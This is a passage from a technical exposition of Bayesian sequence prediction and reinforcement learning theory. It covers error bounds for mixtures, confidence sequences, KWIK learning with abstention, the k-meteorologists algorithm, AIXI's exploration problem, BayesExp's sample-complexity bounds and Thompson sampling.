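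Solomonoff's prior causes a further problem, because its entropy is infinite. The models that produce n ones and then zeros, one for each n, are enough to show this. A program can specify n in about log₂n + 2 log₂log₂n bits, so the model's weight, roughly 2^(−K(ν)), is at least some constant times 1/(n ln²n). For weights below 1/e, w ln(1/w) increases with w, so each of these models adds at least a constant times 1/(n ln n) to the entropy. The sum of 1/(n ln n) over all n diverges, and the remaining computable measures can only add to it.

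Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved the corresponding result for every universal probability on finite strings. For the weights 2^(−K(s)), he argues by contradiction. If the sum of K(s) 2^(−K(s)) were finite, its terms could be scaled to form a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. A universal probability dominates every such semimeasure up to a constant factor, so K(s) would be bounded, which is false.

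With this prior, the bounds in Theorems 5 and 9, and in Theorem 10 as printed, are all infinite. The corrected bound for ĥ_t is finite because it has no entropy term, but it is too large to be useful. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, 1/w_μ is about 2^1000 and the bound on the expected total of ĥ_t exceeds 10^304, while Solomonoff's theorem limits the expected KL error itself to 693. These theorems give no finite bound for d̂_t.

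### A simulation with coins

On an easy problem ĥ_t does far better than its theorem promises. Lattimore and colleagues took 41 coins, with probabilities of a 1 spaced evenly from 0 to 1, gave them equal weights and set δ = 0.1. They drew 20,000 sequences of 100 tosses from the fair coin and averaged ĥ_t over them. For comparison they used two margins of error based on Hoeffding's inequality,

f_t = √( ln(2/δ)/(2t) ) and g_t = √( ln(2t(t+1)/δ)/(2t) ).

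The margin f_t is valid at any single time chosen in advance, while g_t is valid at all times simultaneously. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag also recorded the value that the actual error stayed below in 90% of the sequences.

They found that ĥ_t stayed close to f_t and to the 90% value, and doubted that any method could do much better. A run with 21 coins gave almost the same result. f_t and g_t are best compared with √ĥ_t, because they bound a difference between two probabilities and ĥ_t bounds a squared distance. After 100 tosses that alternate between 1 and 0, the coins from 0.375 to 0.625 are still plausible, so ĥ is about 0.016 and its square root is 0.126, while f is 0.122 and g is 0.247. Theorem 10 bounds the expected total squared distance for this class at about 800, although the total over 100 steps cannot exceed 200 because each squared distance is at most 2.

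The paper lists several ways the comparison is uneven. The margin f_t only has to hold at one time, which is easier, and it concerns total variation distance, which is smaller than Hellinger distance. The 90% value applies to one coin and one time, while ĥ_t must cover all 41 coins and all times. g_t comes from a crude use of the union bound, and a better construction would probably bring it close to f_t. The experiment also covers only independent tosses of a single true coin, whereas the theorems hold for arbitrary sources.

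### Anytime-valid inference

The plausible set belongs to a family of methods that statisticians have developed rapidly since 2013. To test whether a model ν is true, a statistician can follow the ratio ξ/ν and reject ν if the ratio ever reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, this test rejects a true model with probability at most δ, however often the statistician looks at the data. Such a ratio is called a test martingale if its expected value under ν stays at 1, and a test supermartingale if that expected value may also fall. Lattimore and colleagues called testing with this ratio "not exactly a new idea" and cited a 2011 survey by Shafer, Shen, Vereshchagin and Vovk.

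A single such piece of evidence is now called an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, notes that when the hypothesis is a single distribution, every Bayes factor with a fixed prior is an e-value. The ratio ξ/ν is a Bayes factor of this kind. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the resulting sequential tests, and *SLICE* (2026) collects the parameters they have not rejected, those whose test martingale is still below 1/α, where α corresponds to δ. A set built this way is called a confidence sequence, and it contains the true parameter at all times with the stated probability.

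*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that does not require w_μ. In our notation, its set contains every model with ν(x) ≥ δ ξ(x), that is, every model whose posterior weight is at least δ times its own prior weight. The 2013 set compares every posterior weight with δ w_μ. If all models have equal prior weights, the two conditions are the same, except that M_t never readmits a model. The newer construction also covers continuous families of models, and the paper extends it to approximate Bayesian computation and to classes that do not contain the truth.

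The guarantee that h_t stays below the largest h_t(ν, ξ) in the set does not require w_μ, but in an infinite class that bound need not shrink. Suppose the true model produces only ones, and the class also contains, for every n, the model that produces n ones and then zeros. After n ones, the model that predicts a 0 next has made no mistakes. Its posterior weight is above its prior weight, so it belongs to Kirschner and colleagues' set. Its squared Hellinger distance from the mixture approaches the maximum of 2 as n grows, even though the actual error tends to zero. The 2013 set excludes all but finitely many of these models because their prior weights are below δ w_μ. Knowing w_μ, or a lower limit for it, therefore makes ĥ_t converge.

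A forecaster can sometimes shrink the set further by giving up some generality. De la Peña and colleagues show that a forecaster who commits to stopping after N observations can reject a model at a threshold lower than 1/δ, if the terms in their identity are computable. Monitoring beyond step N may then break the guarantee.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same reasoning to bound the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. They too start from the fact that the posterior weight of the truth stays above δ w_μ with probability at least 1 − δ. They rank the models by posterior weight and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If α is less than δ w_μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is among the kept models at every step, and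 the highest probability of harm that any kept model assigns is an upper bound on the true probability.

They tested this on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high, with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the rewards. The guarantee at δ = 0.1 would require α below about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, the rule seldom intervened, and its estimates of the danger of the riskier actions were usually too low.

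## Uses in learning with abstention and in reinforcement learning

A forecaster that can bound its own error can decline to forecast when the bound is too large. Lattimore and colleagues used ĥ_t in this way for "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework that Lihong Li, Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner must be accurate whenever it predicts, but it may output "I don't know" a limited number of times.

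### Predicting or abstaining

The learner and the environment are both given the K models, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The environment secretly picks one model as the true one. At each step the learner either gives a distribution for the next symbol or abstains. If the distribution's Hellinger error is above ε, the run fails. Otherwise the learner sees the symbol and the run continues. A KWIK learner fails with probability at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ it keeps its abstentions below a fixed limit. Ideally the limit is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

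The algorithm in the 2013 paper starts with equal weights. At each step, it computes ĥ_t, the largest distance between the mixture's forecast and that of any model still in the plausible set. It outputs the mixture's forecast if ĥ_t is at most ε and abstains otherwise.

Theorem 12 states that this learner is KWIK, and the proof takes two lines. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error never exceeds ĥ_t, so every forecast the learner makes is within the tolerance. Each abstention adds more than ε to the total of ĥ_t, and with probability at least 1 − δ that total is at most a constant times K ln(K/δ). The number of abstentions is therefore at most of order

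(K/ε) ln(K/δ).

The corrections to Theorem 10 change only the constant. A learner could use the KL bound d̂_t instead, but its limit on abstentions would contain a factor of 1/δ² in place of the logarithm.

Many applications use a tolerance in total variation distance. The square of this distance is at most h, so a learner who wants forecasts within ε in total variation runs the algorithm with tolerance ε². The limit becomes (K/ε²) ln(K/δ). Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the limit by four.

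In the example with 100 models, where model k produces k ones and then zeros, the learner is very cautious. While n models remain, ĥ is 2 − 2/√n and the true error is 2 − 2√(1 − 1/n). With a tolerance of ε = 0.5, ĥ falls below the tolerance only when a single model is left, so the learner abstains 99 times. The true error exceeds the tolerance only once, when two models remain and it is 0.586.

Yet no deterministic learner could safely abstain less often here. Before each of the first 99 symbols, one surviving model gives probability 1 to a 0 and the others give probability 1 to a 1. To be within 0.5 of either prediction, a forecast must give the predicted symbol a probability of at least 0.5625, and no forecast can do that for both symbols. Any forecast would therefore fail under some model that fits all the symbols seen so far.

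### The k-meteorologist algorithm

Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, had already obtained a limit of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) for a closely related problem. They imagine someone who moves to a town with k radio and TV stations. Each morning every station's meteorologist gives a probability of rain, and the newcomer wants to find out whom to trust. The conditions behind the forecasts may vary in any way from day to day, so the newcomer cannot wait for the same conditions to recur and count the rainy days.

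Their algorithm compares the meteorologists in pairs. If all the remaining forecasts lie within ε of each other, it predicts the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. Otherwise it abstains and observes whether it rains. For each pair whose forecasts differ by at least ε/2, it then adds each meteorologist's squared error to a running total kept for that pair. After m such observations of a pair, it discards the meteorologist with the larger total. The meteorologist who forecasts the true probabilities has the smallest squared error on average, and with m of order (1/ε²) ln(k/δ), the algorithm is unlikely ever to discard that meteorologist.

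The limit on abstentions grows only like k ln k, although there are about k²/2 pairs of meteorologists. When two forecasts are more than ε apart, the true probability is at least ε/2 away from one of them, so every abstention advances a comparison that involves the true meteorologist. Only k − 1 pairs include the true meteorologist, and each needs at most m observations.

Diuk and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order. They built a case in which the learner must eliminate the k − 1 wrong meteorologists one at a time, and each elimination is as hard as telling which of two slot machines pays more often.

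The Bayesian learner matches this guarantee without improving it, but it discards models differently. It updates each model's weight after every symbol, so it immediately eliminates a model that gave probability zero to a symbol that then occurs. The k-meteorologist algorithm keeps such a model until a comparison has reached m observations. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the Bayesian learner would abstain less often in practice, but they ran no experiments. The Bayesian learner is also faster if each model's forecast takes constant time, because its time per step is proportional to the number of models, K, while that of a simple implementation of the pairwise method is proportional to K². With 1,000 models, the Bayesian learner needs 1,000 forecasts per step, while the pairwise method needs about 500,000 comparisons.

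Diuk and colleagues' learner finds out whether it rained only on days when it abstained, whereas Lattimore and colleagues' Bayesian learner has the advantage of seeing every symbol. The Bayesian method still works under the stricter rule if each model's forecast depends only on the day's conditions. The learner then updates its weights only after abstaining. It decides whether to look before the symbol appears, so Ville's inequality and the Hellinger bounds hold for the symbols it does see. If the models' forecasts depend on the whole past sequence, the learner cannot compute them because it has not seen every symbol.

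Conditions that vary arbitrarily are also a problem for Solomonoff induction, whose guarantees require a computable distribution for the entire sequence. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. In a paper for ALT 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict the repeated bits if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Without the rescaling, it can fail on very simple patterns of this sort. Their result covers classification, where a learner predicts labels but not the inputs that come with them.

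Diuk and colleagues wanted to use the algorithm in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act. If the agent knows which forecasts it cannot trust, it knows where it needs more data. They considered environments whose state consists of n variables, each depending on at most D others, and treated every set of D variables that could influence another as a meteorologist. This reduced the experience needed to find the right sets from order n^(2D) to order n^D. In a simulated market with six stocks, their agent did about as well as one that knew the dependencies from the start.

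### Why good prediction does not ensure good action

A reinforcement learning agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. A model of the environment gives the probabilities of these for every history and action, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, each model becomes an ordinary probability measure on sequences, so the earlier results all apply. The agent soon predicts its observations and rewards well. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the agent's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn then converges to the true value.

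But to choose well, the agent also has to know what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose it can press button A, which always gives a reward of ½, or button B, which always gives 1 in a first environment and always gives 0 in a second. The agent assigns the first environment a prior weight of 0.05, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a factor γ = 0.9. Pressing A forever is worth 5. Trying B once and then staying with the better button is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 5, or about 4.78. So an agent that maximizes expected reward never presses B.

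This agent predicts perfectly. Button A yields ½ in both environments, so the total Hellinger and KL errors are exactly zero. But the agent learns nothing, and if the environment is generous, it forever gets half the reward it could. A prior weight of 0.05 on the true environment limits the expected total KL error to at most ln 20 ≈ 3.0, but an agent acting on the same prior can lose reward at every step.

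AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent, has this weakness. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the Bayes-optimal agent with a Solomonoff prior, which follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture of environments. AIXI explores when it expects exploration to increase its reward, with no guarantee that it will explore often enough. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that its behaviour need not approach the optimum. Leike's 2016 thesis contains a stronger negative result, that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The choice of universal computer can therefore matter a great deal for AIXI, although it matters little for Solomonoff prediction.

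### BayesExp

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) add periods of exploration to the Bayes-optimal policy. Their algorithm, BayesExp, takes a finite class of K environments with equal weights. They measure error by Hellinger and total variation distance, citing the 2013 results on the weakness of KL bounds as the reason.

An agent has to look further ahead than the next symbol. BayesExp uses a horizon of d steps, long enough that later rewards hardly affect the discounted total. For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, d is 68. Lattimore and Hutter therefore extended Hutter and Muchnik's bound to forecasts of d steps at a time. A block of d steps acts as one symbol from a larger alphabet, and as long as the blocks do not overlap, the exponential bound holds unchanged. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared total variation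 distances between the true forecasts and the mixture's add up to less than

ln(1/w_μ) + 2 ln(1/δ).

(The definition of Hellinger distance in the 2014 paper has an additional factor of ½, with which the step to total variation would fail. With the definition used here, the argument is correct.)

BayesExp uses this bound to test every model. Each model has a counter that adds up the squared distances between its forecasts and the mixture's along the agent's path. If a model is true, the mixture should soon agree with it and its counter should stay small. BayesExp discards any model whose counter exceeds ln(4K/δ²), a level that the true model's counter stays below with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

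Before each decision, BayesExp computes how far each remaining model's d-step forecast is from the mixture's, both under the Bayes-optimal policy and under the policies that are optimal for each remaining model. If the largest distance is above ε(1 − γ)/4, the agent follows the corresponding policy for d steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again.

In the example with two buttons, BayesExp would try B even if it began with the sceptical weight of 0.05 on the generous environment. Under the policy of always pressing B, the distance between the generous environment's forecast and the mixture's is 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.0025. The first press shows which environment the agent is in, but the agent keeps pressing B until the 68 steps are over. If the environment is mean, the agent gives up a reward of ½ at each step.

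When no remaining model differs from the mixture by more than the threshold, the mixture's estimate of any candidate policy's value over the horizon is within ε/4 of the true value. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest estimate, so its true value over the horizon is at most ε/2 below the best possible, which makes it safe to follow.

### Counting the agent's mistakes

The usual measure of such an agent is its sample complexity, the number of steps at which its expected future reward is more than ε below the optimum. For BayesExp, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number is at most

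416 K d / (ε²(1 − γ)²) · ln(4K/δ²).

Since d is of order 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm, the bound grows like K/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) · ln(K/δ).

The counters limit exploration. Each exploration period adds more than ε²(1 − γ)²/16 to the counter of at least one remaining model, and a model is removed from the class once its counter passes ln(4K/δ²). This accounts for 16 of the 416. The other 400 covers steps at which the agent is following the Bayes-optimal policy but is likely to start exploring within the next d steps, which lowers the value of its actual behaviour. There cannot be many such steps, because the number of exploration periods is limited.

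With K = 100, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 300 billion steps. But the algorithm does not use the large constant and can learn much faster when the models are easy to tell apart. Lattimore and Hutter show this for slot machines with K arms, where γ = 0 and exactly one arm pays with probability ½. With the same K and δ, ε = 0.01, and the other arms paying with probability 0.1, the general bound is 4.4 billion steps and the bound for this class is about 23,000.

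They also proved that, for suitably hard classes, every algorithm makes a number of mistakes of order K/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(K/δ) in some environment, with probability greater than δ. Only the factor ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) separates this from the upper bound. In the hard class, a safe action always pays ½, while a risky action pays 1 or 0 and is slightly worse than the safe one until a certain time, after which it is slightly better. The K environments differ in when the change comes. The safe action reveals nothing, so at each possible time of change the agent has to try the risky action about (1/ε²) ln(K/δ) times. If the change comes last of all, nearly all these trials are mistakes. (The published formula has the opposite sign, so that the risky action starts out better. An agent could then keep taking it until it turned worse, and would make its mistakes around only one of the K times.)

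Sample complexity compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent that explores its way into a trap counts as optimal from then on if no policy could get it out. The measure also ignores computing time. To compare two forecasts over 68 steps, BayesExp may have to sum over every possible history, and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ of these even if each step has only two outcomes.

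BayesExp improved on MERL, an algorithm from *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2013). MERL finds the two plausible models and the policy for which the predicted rewards differ most. It follows that policy if the difference is large, and drops a model when the rewards it receives differ too much from the model's predictions. Its bound grows like K ln²K, compared with K ln K for BayesExp. MERL leaves much of the agent's data unused because it compares only two models in each exploration period and ignores all observations except the rewards. The paper also covers some infinite classes. If the class is compact, meaning that for any accuracy a finite number of models can approximate all of them, the size of that finite set replaces K. For classes that are not compact, there is in general no finite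 bound.

### Countable classes and Lattimore's thesis

The 2013 prediction theorems allow infinitely many models, which AIXI requires. For agents, results on countable classes mostly concern behaviour in the limit. Lattimore's thesis at the Australian National University, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, covers both prediction, where the forecasts do not affect the environment, and the full problem of acting in it. He derives limiting results and finite sample-complexity bounds for both, ignoring computing time. He finds that learning is impossible in some extreme cases, especially for agents that act.

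An earlier version of BayesExp, also Lattimore's, explores by maximizing expected information gain, the quantity that c_t measures for a single symbol. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives the intuition that such agents succeed because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration eventually dies away. Theorem 5 shows the same for prediction when the prior has finite entropy. The 2020 paper lists BayesExp as weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its performance approaches the optimum on average over time. A later agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its performance approaches the optimum without averaging, if the discounting is geometric or similar.

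Thompson sampling explores more simply. The agent draws one model at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that this policy's expected value approaches the optimum in any countable class of environments. The agent tries only what would be best under some model it still believes possible, so its exploration is more closely tied to reward than a search for information is. The theorem gives no rate of convergence because it assumes so little about the environments.
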